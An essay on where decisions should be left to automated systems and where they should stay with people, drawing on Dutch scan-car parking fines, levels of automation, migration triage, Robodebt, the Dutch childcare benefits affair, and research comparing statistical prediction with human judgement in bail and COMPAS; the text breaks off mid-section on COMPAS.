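# Which decisions should be left to automated systems and which should remain with humans

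## What does it mean to leave a decision to a machine?

Automated decision-making is the use of machines to decide individual cases that a person would otherwise judge. Public authorities use software to issue fines and sort visa applications, banks use it to score credit applicants, hospitals use it to read scans, and armed forces use it to propose targets. The philosopher Vincent C. Müller expects the practice to move from small matters such as parking tickets to consequential ones. He concludes that societies must work out where machines should help people judge, where they may take over, and where they should do neither. Drawing these lines requires an account of what a machine has taken over when it "decides", and the everyday contrast between human and machine does not explain this well.

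### Decision machines

In Müller and Hähnel's *Was ist, was kann, was soll KI?* (2024), a book-length conversation between the two philosophers, Müller suggests treating AI systems as decision machines. They take in a question, along with any relevant standards of value, and produce a decision. The question may be whether the thing in view is a cat, whether an employee deserves promotion, or whether to utter a certain sentence now. He observes that people make such decisions all day, mostly without noticing, so the model covers a great deal. It does not cover physical action, since a decision machine can decide whether to lift a stone but needs a robot arm to lift it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* uses the same model and tentatively links it to rational choice theory, in which an agent picks the option that best serves its preferences.

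Müller holds that to a machine nothing is better or worse than anything else, and that people have built in whatever preferences it works with. A promotion system, for example, ranks employees by a standard that someone chose or that comes from someone's earlier decisions about whom to promote.

Müller uses "decision" broadly. In ordinary speech, recognising a cat is a finding, and only the promotion is a decision. Calling both decisions makes sense for an engineer, since the machinery may be the same, but it blurs a difference that matters to the person concerned, because a score doesn't change their position until something follows from it. In the narrower sense needed here, an *automated decision* is one in which a machine determines the outcome of an individual case and no person judges that case before the outcome takes effect. *Decision support* is a machine's score, forecast or recommendation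 that a person is meant to weigh before deciding. *Delegation* means handing a decision to another agent or system while keeping the power to take it back.

Decision machines also differ in where their rules come from. Some follow instructions that a programmer wrote, such as printing a notice if a number plate has no entry in the database. Anyone who can read the code can say why the notice went out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that most industrial robots still follow such scripts completely, with very little sensing and no learning. Others use machine learning. Developers collect examples, such as a million photographs of number plates labelled with the correct characters, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the program until its answers fit the examples, without anyone writing a rule for telling an 8 from a B.

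### One parking fine, step by step

A single parking fine can involve both sorts of software. At least forty Dutch municipalities now check parked cars with scan cars, which photograph number plates as they drive past. *Inzet van scanauto's voor parkeerhandhaving*, a report by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), puts the yearly totals at 250 to 375 million scans and 3 to 5 million fines, or about one fine for every eighty scans.

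The first step is to read the plate. Amsterdam's scan cars cover more than 190,000 parking spaces, according to the Dutch government's Algorithm Register, a public list of the algorithms that authorities use. Image-recognition software picks out the plates, and the car's own system makes bystanders unrecognisable. An inspector on foot reads plates too, but more slowly. DutchNews.nl's *Technology gets parking fines wrong in one in 10 cases* (2026) explains that the gain in efficiency attracts local councils.

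Next, software runs a simple database query, looking up the plate in the National Parking Register to see whether the car has a right to park there.

Then someone or something has to apply the rule. A missing payment is not always an offence, because the driver may be unloading a van or waiting at a traffic light. In Amsterdam, an inspector checks photographs of the surroundings for such situations. Another municipality's entry in the Algorithm Register describes a "suspect notification", which a parking controller follows up. The summary in Arnhem's entry, *Parking control scan car*, mentions no step between the missing parking right and the charge.

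The fourth step, setting the penalty, requires no judgement about the individual driver because the municipality has already fixed the amount. Software that fills in the amount therefore doesn't replace any human deliberation. But the same step would be the hardest part of sentencing a burglar.

The notice then goes out automatically, usually by digital mail, and a driver who objects often faces another automated procedure, as NL Times reports. In April 2026 a member of the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of the Dutch parliament, asked the government in writing whether the error rate makes a human check necessary before the fine, and how far largely automated objection procedures are desirable. A government can answer those questions independently. With six steps, each assigned to a person or a machine, there are 64 possible arrangements, and only two of them are purely human or purely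 automatic.

The choice of step matters because errors enter at particular steps. The authority estimates that more than a tenth of the fines, at least 300,000 a year, are wrong. Rotterdam's entry in the Algorithm Register lists a misread plate, an error at the first step, as the main risk. The authority's report, as relayed by NL Times, describes problems at later steps. Nobody can tell from the camera's snapshot whether a car is parked or has stopped for loading, and some disabled drivers hold permits that no database links to a number plate. An officer checks the images but sees only what the camera caught, which leaves open whether the check amounts to control.

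Even in a city where a person approves every fine, a machine alone decides not to fine a car when the register shows a valid parking right. No inspector looks at the photographs, and hardly anyone thinks of this as a decision.

### Levels and loops

Engineers met the same problem in cockpits and control rooms long before municipalities did. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, offered a framework for deciding which functions of a system to automate and how far. They used a ten-step scale that Sheridan had first drawn up with William Verplank in the 1970s:

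1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
4. The computer recommends one.
5. The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then always informs the person.
8. The computer acts and informs the person only on request.
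9. The computer acts and informs the person only if its program calls for it.
10. The computer acts alone and takes no account of the person.

The scale is more useful when combined with the other half of the model, which splits a task into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. Each function has its own level of automation. In Amsterdam, acquiring and analysing parking data are near the top of the scale, while selecting a fine is at about level 5, because an inspector has to agree. A single overall level for the Amsterdam system would obscure the inspector's role, which might be the one thing a driver cares about.

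A single scale can also mislead because a person doesn't always lose control when a machine gains it. Anti-lock brakes completely take over the pumping of the brake pedal, and the driver can steer better as a result. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves stressed that automation changes what people do as well as replacing some of it. The inspector, for example, now looks at pictures instead of walking the street.

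Lawyers and soldiers more often use three broader categories. With a *human in the loop*, no decision takes effect until a person approves it, which corresponds to level 5 and below. With a *human on the loop*, the machine acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Level 6 is the clearest case, and level 7 qualifies only if the person can still undo the act in time. With the human *out of the loop*, nobody approves the decision or is in a position to stop it. A right to object afterwards does not put a person back in the loop, because the fine has already arrived and a review happens only if the driver has the time and skill to ask for one.

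### Systems that officially only assist

Authorities often defend their software by pointing out that an official makes the final decision. In *When Is a Decision Automated?*, Palmiotto (2024) examines that defence in migration and asylum, where Derya Ozkul had surveyed the systems in use across Europe. Palmiotto sorts these systems into four categories by how their output is used in the procedure: solely automated decisions, automated triage, automated suspicion and automated evidence.

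Solely automated decisions turned out to be favourable. Norway's immigration directorate automated the approval of some family-immigration and citizenship applications, and caseworkers handle the rest. Under the rules of ETIAS, the European Union's travel authorisation scheme for visitors who need no visa, the system issues the authorisation if its checks produce no hit, and national officials examine the application if there is a hit. The parking register that silently clears a car works the same way.

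Automated triage sorts cases before an official sees them. After Brexit, the United Kingdom received more than 7.2 million applications from European residents who wished to stay, and software assigned them to caseworkers with suitable experience. A mistake at that stage does little harm, because an official can pass a misdirected file to a colleague. The Home Office's visa "streaming" tool, in use from 2015 to 2020, had more serious consequences. It placed applicants in three risk levels, partly by nationality, and these determined how closely officials examined their applications. When two organisations challenged the tool, the Home Office replied that it was "only used to allocate applications, not to decide them". The Home Office dropped it in August 2020, before a court could hear the case. Applicants of certain nationalities were refused more often and waited longer. The refusals alone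 do not prove that the tool caused them, since its purpose was to pick out weaker applications. Still, officials who search one group's files harder will find more grounds for refusal in that group, whatever the merits of its applications.

Marking people as suspicious does more than sort their cases. Since 2019 the Home Office has used a system that marks couples who plan to marry as green or red, to find sham marriages. A red mark could lead to interviews, house visits and a delay of up to seventy days. The Home Office also called this triage, and Palmiotto objects that the word draws attention away from what happens to the couple. An official chooses each measure, at least formally, but even a couple who get a favourable ruling have already been through the investigation.

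In the last category, the machine supplies evidence. Asha Ali Barre and Alia Musa Hosh, two sisters who had received refugee status in Canada as Somalis, lost it when a tribunal concluded that they were Kenyans who had entered under other names. The main evidence was a photo comparison by facial-recognition software. People made the decision, but once the tribunal accepted the match, the sisters lost their credibility and there was little left to weigh. A Canadian court found the decision unreasonable and procedurally unfair in 2022.

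Palmiotto does not go so far as to call these outputs decisions, and European data-protection law reserves its special safeguards for cases without meaningful human involvement. But her cases support the stronger view that a system in effect decides to the extent that its output rules out conclusions the official could otherwise have reached, or causes the harm before the official reaches any conclusion. By that measure, the software that assigned the settlement files only assisted, while the facial-recognition system came close to making the decision itself.

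### Who keeps the judgement

This way of sorting assumes that each system has a fixed task. Large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and answer in ordinary language, do not. An official may use the same model to correct spelling and to draft a refusal. Mühlhoff (2026), in *New open-access article*, therefore classifies uses instead of systems, according to how much judgement the user delegates to the model and how much *epistemic control* the user retains, meaning how well the user still commands the knowledge behind the answer.

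A teacher marking thirty essays can delegate very different amounts of judgement to a model. If she reads the essays, decides the marks and asks the model to polish her comments, she delegates almost no judgement and can check every sentence against what she read. If she pastes in the essays and asks for marks, she delegates the judgement itself. She may keep some control if she knows the essays well, but she has none if she never opened them. The two requests look much alike on the screen, so Mühlhoff treats the prompt, the written instruction to the model, as a record of who does which part of the thinking. His case studies concern automated grading and the termination of contracts in public administration, where the interface and the institutional setting can hide how much judgement people have delegated.

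He concludes that using a machine is defensible only if it remains a tool, with a person who judges independently and can justify the result. Anything less, he argues, threatens to become "moral abdication". The two measures are clearly a better way to describe what is handed over than asking whether a human was involved. But the conclusion needs more argument, since people rely every day on doctors and surveyors whose reasoning they could not reproduce, and few would call that abdication.

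### Making a rule and applying it

A council that requires payment for parking makes a rule, and whoever issues the fine applies it. A machine can do either task without the other. A city could let software make the rule by resetting each street's tariff from last week's demand, while inspectors on foot write every ticket by hand. With scan cars, people make the rule and a machine applies it.

A machine that only applies a rule decides nothing if the rule leaves nothing open and the code matches it, because the people who wrote the rule have already decided every case in general terms. A vending machine, for example, does not decide the price of coffee. In the parking case, the code may well not match the rule. Dutch parking rules exempt a driver who is loading or unloading, but the register records only whether a plate has a parking right. Software that fined every car without a parking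 right would enforce a stricter rule than the council adopted, and whoever specified the software would have made that rule.

Machine learning combines the tasks of setting a rule and applying it. Suppose a ministry trains a system on its past investigations of sham marriages. Officials choose the examples and the goal, but the training determines which combinations of age, nationality and travel history count as suspicious, and how much weight each gets. The system then assesses each couple using a rule that no official wrote and perhaps none could state.

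The Court of Justice of the European Union addressed this problem in a 2022 case on the automated screening of air passengers' booking data. As Palmiotto recounts, the court allowed automated systems to compare passengers with criteria fixed in advance, provided that a person reviews each match. It ruled out self-learning systems that can change without human intervention, because neither the reviewer nor the passenger could be certain which standard applied. An agency can meet that objection by freezing the model before use. But the court also objected that passengers cannot effectively challenge a match if nobody can say why an opaque program produced it. Freezing the model does not resolve this, because a frozen model may be as opaque as one that is still learning.

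## Will automated decisions spread from parking tickets to graver matters?

Müller bases his forecast on economics. Councils use scan cars because they save money, and any organisation with many cases and a machine able to process them can expect a similar saving. In his entry for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Müller lists outputs ranging from recommending a restaurant to refusing bail to identifying a military target. The same sort of decision machine produces all of them, so the technology itself does not limit automation to small matters.

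### The argument

Put in order, the steps in his published work run as follows:

1. Decision machines can produce trivial and grave decisions alike.
2. Prediction is getting easier and therefore cheaper.
3. Higher productivity gains require machines with more autonomy.
4. Organisations will pursue those gains where they can.
5. Automated decisions will therefore spread, to grave matters among others.
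6. More autonomy brings more risk.
7. The development therefore runs towards higher risk.

The entry goes straight from productivity to the direction of development without stating the fourth step, though the conclusion depends on it. "Autonomy" has a modest, technical meaning here. In the lecture slides *Overview*, Müller (2021) describes a system as autonomous relative to something and to some degree. A scan car is highly autonomous relative to the parking inspector but not at all relative to the council that sets the tariffs. Müller adds that more autonomy means less control, which explains the sixth step.

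The Dutch parking figures show why productivity can be expected to depend on machines deciding alone. Suppose an inspector needs one minute to check a photograph and works 1,600 hours a year. Checking all 3 to 5 million fines would then take about 30 to 50 inspectors, while checking all 250 to 375 million scans would take between 2,600 and 3,900. Cities can pay inspectors to check the fines, but checking every scan would cost more than the scan cars save, so a machine alone clears the cars whose parking has been paid for.

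The fourth step is weaker because companies and public bodies give up savings when a statute, a court or the fear of liability makes them too expensive. Müller's own entry includes an example, the prediction that AI personal assistants will face significant hurdles until someone clarifies who is responsible for what they do.

The seven steps do not establish where automation should stop. In his conversation with Hähnel, Müller remarks that almost every field of human life, including AI, has a gap between what one can do and what one should do. He does not regard every advance in automation as a loss. In a 2014 policy memo, *Killer Robots: Regulate, Don't Ban*, Müller and Thomas Simpson predicted that autonomous weapons would become widespread within years rather than decades. They argued for regulation instead of a ban because the weapons might reduce suffering and death in war. Campaigners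 for a ban could accept the same forecast and still conclude that the weapons should be banned.

Still, Müller's forecast makes most sense as a claim that pressure will push automation into grave decisions unless somebody prevents it. If nothing could prevent it, there would be little purpose in the social debate about AI that he was calling for, according to Dege (2023) in *AI leads to a cultural upheaval*. But stating a norm is not enough. Companies and governments automated management decisions even after a 1979 IBM presentation included a slide stating that a computer "can never be held accountable" and must therefore never make one. The American Philosophical Association's blog post *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* (2023) reproduces the slide.

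### What drives the spread

The most obvious reason for automated decisions to spread is that they could save money. Langer (2024), in *Decision-making power and responsibility in an automated administration*, observes that AI attracts public administrations because it promises greater accuracy and efficiency, which would free up resources. But cheaper prediction need not mean fewer human decisions. In *Prediction Machines* (2018), the economists Ajay Agrawal, Joshua Gans and Avi Goldfarb point out that when one good gets cheaper, the goods used with it become more valuable, and they count human judgement among the goods used with prediction. A hospital that can forecast more illnesses may need more doctors to discuss with patients what to do about them. Whether cheaper prediction leads to more or fewer human decisions depends on whether the organisation wants to pay for what a person adds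 to the forecast, which a parking department usually doesn't.

Existing systems also make the next one easier to adopt. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh gives the example of street cameras in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003). Once a city has bought the cameras, adding face recognition costs little, so voters who would have refused to pay for both together may accept the addition. Statutes can have the same effect. Since the early 2000s, Australia's social security law has allowed the head of the responsible department to use computer programs for any decision the law assigns to that office, from recording a change of address to demanding thousands of dollars.

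Software that only advises staff can also end up making the decisions, often without anyone announcing a change. An agency buys software that flags cases for its staff. The staff agree with it most of the time, and a manager looking for savings notices how much the agency spends on having them confirm its results. In Australia, software had for years compared benefit records with tax records and passed the mismatches to compliance officers. From 2016, the same comparison could produce a debt without an officer's involvement.

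In private life, automation can spread from a shop recommending products to a program buying them for the customer. Müller's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such automated buying as the culmination of online manipulation, because a company no longer needs to influence a customer who has handed over the choice. The entry does not mention that a customer might also use such a program as protection, by having it ignore advertising.

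### Extrapolation or slippery slope?

Müller takes a trend and its causes and infers where the trend will lead. His inference fails if those causes stop operating along the way. He does not oppose automated parking fines, so he is not making a slippery-slope argument, in which someone opposes a harmless first step because they expect a harmful last one to follow.

Parking enforcement is easy to automate because a fixed rule covers most cases, a database holds most of the facts, and there are millions of cases. None of these reasons depends on the size of the fine. Sentencing a burglar differs in each respect, since the judge chooses from a range of penalties, learns the facts from witnesses and deals with one defendant at a time. The spread of scan cars therefore gives little reason to expect automated sentencing. Language models have lowered one barrier, because they can process witness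 statements that older software could not use, but they do not settle what the burglar deserves.

Other grave decisions are much more like parking tickets. A demand to repay welfare benefits follows a formula, draws on official records and may go to hundreds of thousands of people. The Blog of the APA describes automation as useful for tedious, routine decisions with clear and consistent criteria. These demands fit that description for the agency, but they can be catastrophic for the people who receive them, who may lose money they need for rent.

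Automation also has not always spread from small decisions to grave ones. American lenders were using statistical credit scores decades before any Dutch council ran a scan car. They had repayment records early, and the importance of a loan to the applicant did not deter them. It is sounder to expect automation to spread from one high-volume, record-based decision to the next, whatever the stakes. Benefits offices are a good place to test this prediction.

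### How far governments have gone

Official counts of government AI have risen quickly. In July 2025 the US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that eleven agencies had listed 1,110 uses of AI in 2024, up from 571 in 2023. Their listed uses of generative AI, which produces text or images, rose from 32 to 282. The full federal inventory for 2024 contained more than 2,000 uses, and agencies marked roughly one in six as affecting people's rights or safety. Canada opened its first federal AI register in November 2025 with more than 400 systems.

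European audits suggest that such lists leave out many systems. The Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in Dutch central government in October 2024. Government bodies had entered only about 5 per cent of them in the public Algorithm Register and had assessed the risks of fewer than half. In the United Kingdom, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee complained in March 2025 that departments had published only 33 records under the government's algorithmic transparency standard by January 2025.

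These figures count systems, so a program that summarises documents for twenty civil servants counts the same as one that stops benefits across a whole country. Many of the entries are office tools that make no decisions about people. The growth in the American numbers shows that agencies are adopting AI, which is good evidence for the premise about cost, but it is little help in estimating how many automated decisions people now receive.

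The inventories can also miss simple automation, because most definitions of AI exclude plain software that applies a formula. Some of the most damaging automation has been of this sort. An inventory limited to AI could have left out Australia's Robodebt scheme, because its decisive step was dividing annual income by 26 to estimate fortnightly income.

### Robodebt

Australians on unemployment and similar benefits report their earnings every fortnight, and by law each payment depends on what they earned in that fortnight. The tax office has earnings records from employers, usually as a total for the year. When the two records disagreed, a compliance officer used to investigate, if necessary by asking the employer for payslips. Officers could handle about 20,000 such cases a year.

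The government announced a larger programme in its 2015 budget, expecting big savings, and moved it online in 2016. Software now sent each person with a mismatch a letter asking for an explanation, sometimes about jobs they had left years before. If the person did not reply, or could not produce the payslips, the software divided the annual earnings evenly across fortnights, calculated a debt from the result, and often added a 10 per cent penalty. At its height the scheme started about 20,000 cases a week.

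Averaging is accurate for people with a steady wage, but they seldom need unemployment benefits. A person might earn 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and correctly report no income for the other half. The tax record shows 26,000 dollars for the year but, as often happened, not when in the year the person earned it. The software assigns 1,000 dollars to each of the 26 fortnights, so it wrongly calculates an overpayment for each of the thirteen in which the person earned nothing.

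The error lay in how the department established the facts, not in its arithmetic. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints against federal agencies, examined the scheme in 2017 and accepted that the debts were accurate on the information the department had. But that information was limited because the department had stopped looking for more. It required recipients to establish the facts, which its own officers had previously done, and treated their silence as confirmation. Early letters did not even give the compliance helpline's phone number.

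In December 2014 lawyers in the Department of Social Services had also warned officials that spreading income over a year might not be consistent with the legislation. The scheme went ahead without a change in the law and ran until November 2019, when the government conceded a Federal Court case brought by Deanna Amato, a local government employee. She had received a demand for about 2,750 dollars, and the government had taken her tax refund to cover part of it. The court declared that the debt had no valid basis.

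In a class action, the government had admitted by 2021 to raising unlawful debts of about 1.76 billion Australian dollars against some 433,000 people, or roughly 4,000 dollars each, and to collecting about 751 million. It repaid the money, cancelled the remaining debts and paid a settlement of 112 million dollars, which also covered legal costs. Justice Bernard Murphy, who approved the settlement, called the affair a shameful chapter in the administration of the social security system. In September 2025, after new evidence emerged, the government agreed to pay a further 475 million dollars.

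Much of the new evidence came from a royal commission led by Catherine Holmes, a former chief justice of Queensland. In July 2023 it reported that Robodebt was "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It made 57 recommendations, including a consistent legal framework for automated decisions and a body to monitor them. The commission had heard from the mothers of two young men who took their own lives after the agency pursued them for debts. It also calculated that the scheme, which was supposed to save billions, had cost the government a net sum of more than half a billion dollars.

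That last figure complicates the economic argument for Müller's forecast. The expectation of a saving was enough to make the department automate. Agencies do not see the true cost of a wrong decision as long as the people who receive it bear that cost, so pressure to automate can persist even where automation saves no money overall.

The scandal in Michigan did not protect people in Australia from a similar scheme. Between 2013 and 2015 the American state's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to accuse benefit claimants of fraud, in many cases with no human review. One of its methods, as in Australia, was to spread a person's earnings evenly over weeks. When the agency reviewed about 22,000 findings that the computer had made alone, it reversed 93 per cent. Australia put its own scheme online a year after Michigan had stopped.

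Australia has had a similar but smaller failure since Robodebt. In August 2025 the Ombudsman reported that software had led to the unlawful cancellation of 964 jobseekers' payments between 2022 and 2024. Parliament had amended the law to make officials consider each person's circumstances before cancelling a payment, but nobody had changed the system to match. Robodebt's designers, by contrast, had disregarded the law from the beginning.

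### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

The Dutch affair is a less clear case of automation, because officials took part throughout. Working parents can claim a childcare allowance, which the tax administration pays in advance and checks afterwards. Parents must pay a share of the cost themselves, and for years the administration read the law to mean that a parent who could not prove she had paid her full share had no right to any allowance. A parent who had received 10,000 euros and was 500 euros short on her share would have to return all 10,000. Parents with several children could owe several times that amount.

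Families came under suspicion in two ways. From 2013 an anti-fraud team investigated entire childminding agencies, and officials stopped the allowances of parents who used them, often before establishing that the parent had done anything wrong. In the same period the tax administration used a self-learning model to score applications by their risk of error or fraud, and staff reviewed those with the highest scores. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International criticised the model for treating the lack of Dutch nationality as a risk factor, and reported that the reviewing officials were not told why an application had scored highly. The Dutch data protection authority found the use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and fined the tax administration 2.75 million euros in 2021.

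Officials labelled many parents who came under suspicion as having acted with intent or gross negligence, which barred them from an affordable repayment plan. Parents lost homes and jobs, and many relationships broke down under the debts. The highest administrative court upheld the all-or-nothing reading of the law until October 2019, when it ruled that the administration could reclaim a proportionate amount.

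In December 2020 a parliamentary committee's report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice"), concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It blamed the tax administration, the ministers, the legislature and the courts. Mark Rutte's government resigned in January 2021. Parents whom the state recognises as victims receive at least 30,000 euros and relief from many of their debts. By 2025 nearly 70,000 parents had applied and the authorities had recognised more than 40,000, at a cost of several billion euros.

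In the Dutch affair, a model helped choose whom officials examined, and it chose unfairly. But the all-or-nothing rule, the group investigations and the dismissal of the parents' appeals did not come from the model, so the evidence supports a narrower charge than the common one that an algorithm caused the disaster. In Palmiotto's terms, this was automated suspicion. Robodebt included automated decisions in the strict sense, because software determined the debt. In both cases, legislators and managers adopted a harsh or unlawful rule, and the system then applied it to people faster than complaints could come back. The officials' involvement did little to help the Dutch parents, because the officials were applying the rule too.

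### Where automation has retreated

Robodebt and the Dutch affair cannot show how often automation goes wrong, because inquiries investigate failures and not software that pays allowances correctly and on time. They do confirm that automation has reached decisions that can ruin people. Other cases show that courts and voters can reverse its spread.

In February 2020 the District Court of The Hague struck down the legislation behind SyRI, short for "system risk indication". The system linked records on work, taxes, benefits, housing, debts and other matters from several public bodies and searched them for signs of fraud. Municipalities had used it in poorer neighbourhoods. A hit produced a report that could lead to an investigation, but did not itself cut off a benefit. The government kept the risk model secret, arguing that people would otherwise adapt their behaviour to it.

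A coalition of civil-rights groups, the trade union federation FNV and two writers sued the state. The court accepted that fighting fraud was a legitimate aim and that new technology could serve it. But Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects the right to respect for private life, requires a fair balance between that aim and the intrusion. The court held that the legislation failed this test because it was not transparent or verifiable enough. Without seeing how the model worked, neither the people affected nor the judges could check whether it discriminated. The state did not appeal.

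The judgment ended one system, but interest in such systems continued. In June 2024 the Dutch Senate passed a law allowing public bodies, and in some cases private ones, to pool data against fraud and organised crime. Opponents had long called the bill "Super SyRI". Supporters answer that it contains safeguards the old legislation lacked, an expected change given that the judgment concerned missing safeguards. Both descriptions fit a pattern in which losing in court changes the way the state automates decisions more than it reduces automation.

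Governments can abandon an automated system much faster when its decisions affect many voters' families. When England cancelled school examinations in 2020 because of the pandemic, the examinations regulator, Ofqual, used a statistical model to set final grades. The model relied heavily on each school's past results, so a strong pupil at a school that had rarely produced top grades could lose a university place because of earlier pupils' results. It lowered nearly 40 per cent of the grades that teachers had proposed. Pupils protested, and four days after the results came out the government abandoned the model in favour of the teachers' grades. Those were noticeably more generous, so the change won acceptance but made the grades somewhat less comparable with those of other years.

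Pupils found out within a day that thousands of others had received the same treatment. Recipients of Robodebt letters each faced what looked like a private dispute about old payslips, and it took more than three years to stop the scheme. The contrast suggests that grave decisions are most exposed to automation when the people affected are poor, scattered and unsure whether they have made a mistake themselves. Müller's economic premises leave this out, although an agency saves more when fewer people challenge its decisions.

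Even parking enforcement has become less automated in some places. Many English councils used to send camera cars through the streets and post fines to the owners of illegally parked cars. Ministers called this over-zealous, and since April 2015 the law has required that in most streets an officer fix the ticket to the car or hand it to the driver. Councils may still use cameras in places such as bus lanes and outside schools, where Parliament thought the danger or disruption justified them.

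## Which decisions do machines already make better than people?

Machines decide better than people on some tasks, and the first evidence for this is older than machine learning. Organisations automate decisions to save money and sometimes stop because of protests, but neither the savings nor the protests show whether the machines decide worse than people would have.

### Formulas against clinicians

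In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, a short book about two ways of making a forecast from facts about a person. Grove and Meehl later defined both in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*. In the clinical method, someone thinks the facts over informally, perhaps with colleagues. The mechanical method uses a fixed procedure, such as an equation, so anyone who enters the same facts gets the same forecast. A clerk can do this without a computer, for example by adding up points on a card.

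In one study that Meehl discussed, counsellors read new university students' files, interviewed them, and forecast their grades. The forecasts were no more accurate than those from a formula that used only the student's rank at school and an aptitude test score. Meehl had found about twenty comparisons of this sort, and in nearly all of them the formula did at least as well as the expert.

*Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical predictions about 10 per cent more accurate on average than clinicians' predictions. Depending on the analysis, the formula was substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, the clinician was substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent, and the rest were roughly ties. A narrower review of 67 studies of mental health practitioners, *The Meta-Analysis of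 Clinical Judgment Project* (2006), also found a modest advantage for statistical methods. Much of the practical case for using a formula is that it costs far less than an expert who is only equally accurate.

People seem to be good at gathering information but bad at combining it. An interviewer may notice that a patient is confused, and a formula can use the interviewer's rating as one of its inputs. But the interviewer may give confusion a lot of weight on Monday and little on Thursday, while the formula gives it the same weight every time.

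Meehl allowed for an exception that psychologists still call the broken-leg case. A formula may correctly forecast that a professor goes to the cinema every Friday, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg this morning should ignore it. Real systems can also miss a decisive fact. The textbook chapter *When is automated decision making legitimate?* describes software that assessed whether ill people qualified for a caregiver paid by the state. One field on the form asked about foot problems, and an assessor entered "none" for a person whose foot had been amputated. A caseworker who met this person would have seen at once that the answer was absurd. This example doesn't settle whether caseworkers should be free to overrule the software, because they may also see exceptions where there are none.

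### Noise

Much of the formula's advantage comes from its consistency. In *Noise* (2021), Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein use the word *noise* for unwanted scatter among judgements that ought to agree. In a 1981 study they cite, 208 American federal judges sentenced the same sixteen hypothetical offenders. The judges all agreed on whether to imprison in only three cases. The average prison term was seven years, and two judges picked at random differed by about three and a half years on the same offender.

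It is tempting to think that such differences cancel out. They do not, because each offender meets one judge. Statisticians measure total error by squaring each mistake and taking the average, and the result splits into two parts:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the spread of the judgements around their average. Suppose an insurance claim is worth 10,000 euros and three assessors would value it at 7,000, 10,000 and 13,000. Their average is right, so they have no bias, but their average squared error is 6 million. A formula that always gives 11,000 is wrong every time, but its squared error is only 1 million.

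Noise is also unfair in a way that total error doesn't measure. Two applicants who match in every relevant respect may get different answers because different people decided their cases, and neither can plan around a standard that depends on who applies it. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* treats this inconsistency as one form of arbitrariness and distinguishes it from another, the use of a standard with no good reason behind it. A coach who always picks runners by the colour of their shoes is consistent but still arbitrary in the second sense.

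Removing noise improves decisions only if the remaining rule is tolerably good. Robodebt's averaging formula was perfectly consistent, and it gave every person with irregular earnings the same sort of false debt. Officers guessing at the same files would have made varied mistakes, some in the recipient's favour, and the pattern might have been harder to detect afterwards.

Language models can answer the same question differently on different occasions or after a small change in wording, so an official who replaces a points card with a chatbot may bring back some of the inconsistency that the card removed.

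### Jail or release

Bail hearings offer one of the best tests of whether machines make important decisions better than people. An American judge has a few minutes to decide whether a defendant waits for trial at home or in jail, and the decision depends largely on a forecast of what the defendant would do if released. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) used several hundred thousand cases from New York City. They trained a program to estimate the risk that a defendant would not return to court, based on the current charge, criminal record and age. That was the only risk New York law at the time directed judges to consider.

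The researchers then simulated jailing the defendants with the highest estimated risk, and compared the results with the city judges' actual decisions. If the program jailed as many people as the judges did, crime (which here includes failing to appear in court) would fall by up to 24.7 per cent. Alternatively, it could jail up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without increasing crime. Violent crime also fell in the simulations, and the program could achieve these gains while reducing racial disparities.

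The judges made mistakes even in clear-cut cases. They released nearly half of the defendants whom the program placed in the riskiest 1 per cent, and more than half of those released failed to appear in court. Part of the problem was that the judges were inconsistent. When the researchers trained a second program only to imitate the judges, it made better decisions than they did, presumably because it copied their general policy without their day-to-day variation.

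Comparisons between judges and programs face an obstacle called the *selective labels problem*. The records show what released defendants did, but nobody can observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, and judges did not choose at random whom to jail. Suppose judges release young men with long records only when a parent comes to court and promises to bring them back. Most of these young men return, but the data don't record that a parent came. A program trained on the released cases would predict that young men with long records will usually return, and would recommend releasing even those whose parents stayed away.

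Kleinberg and colleagues got around part of this by using the differences between judges. Courts assigned cases more or less by chance, so lenient and strict judges saw similar defendants. The reasoning is easiest to follow with invented numbers:

1. Out of 100 defendants, a lenient judge releases 90 and a strict judge releases 80.
2. The program takes the lenient judge's 90 and picks the ten riskiest to jail, which leaves 80 at liberty.
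3. The records show how all of those 80 behaved, because the lenient judge did release them.
4. The researchers compare their crime rate with that of the strict judge's 80.

The program never has to release anyone whose behaviour is unknown, so the missing records don't affect this comparison, and the program again chose better than the stricter judges. But this method can only test jailing more people than the lenient judges did. To estimate how many jailed defendants a court could safely release, the researchers had to assume that they would behave much like released defendants with similar records, and then test how wrong that assumption could be before the gains disappeared. The large figures are therefore less certain, and they come from a simulation in which the court always follows the program.

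### COMPAS

COMPAS, another American risk tool, has a much worse reputation. It is a commercial product that estimates how likely a defendant is to offend again. According to *Psychological AI*, courts have consulted it about more than a million defendants. It uses over 130 variables, and the company does not disclose how the tool combines them.

In 2018 the computer scientists Julia Dressel and Hany Farid tested COMPAS against people with no training. They recruited workers on an online job site and showed them short descriptions of real defendants from Broward County, Florida, including each defendant's age, sex, charge and criminal history. The workers guessed who would reoffend within two years, and learned after each guess whether they were right. Their pooled guesses were correct 67 per cent of the time, against 65 per cent for COMPAS. Dressel and Farid also matched the tool's accuracy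 with a formula that used only age and number of previous convictions.

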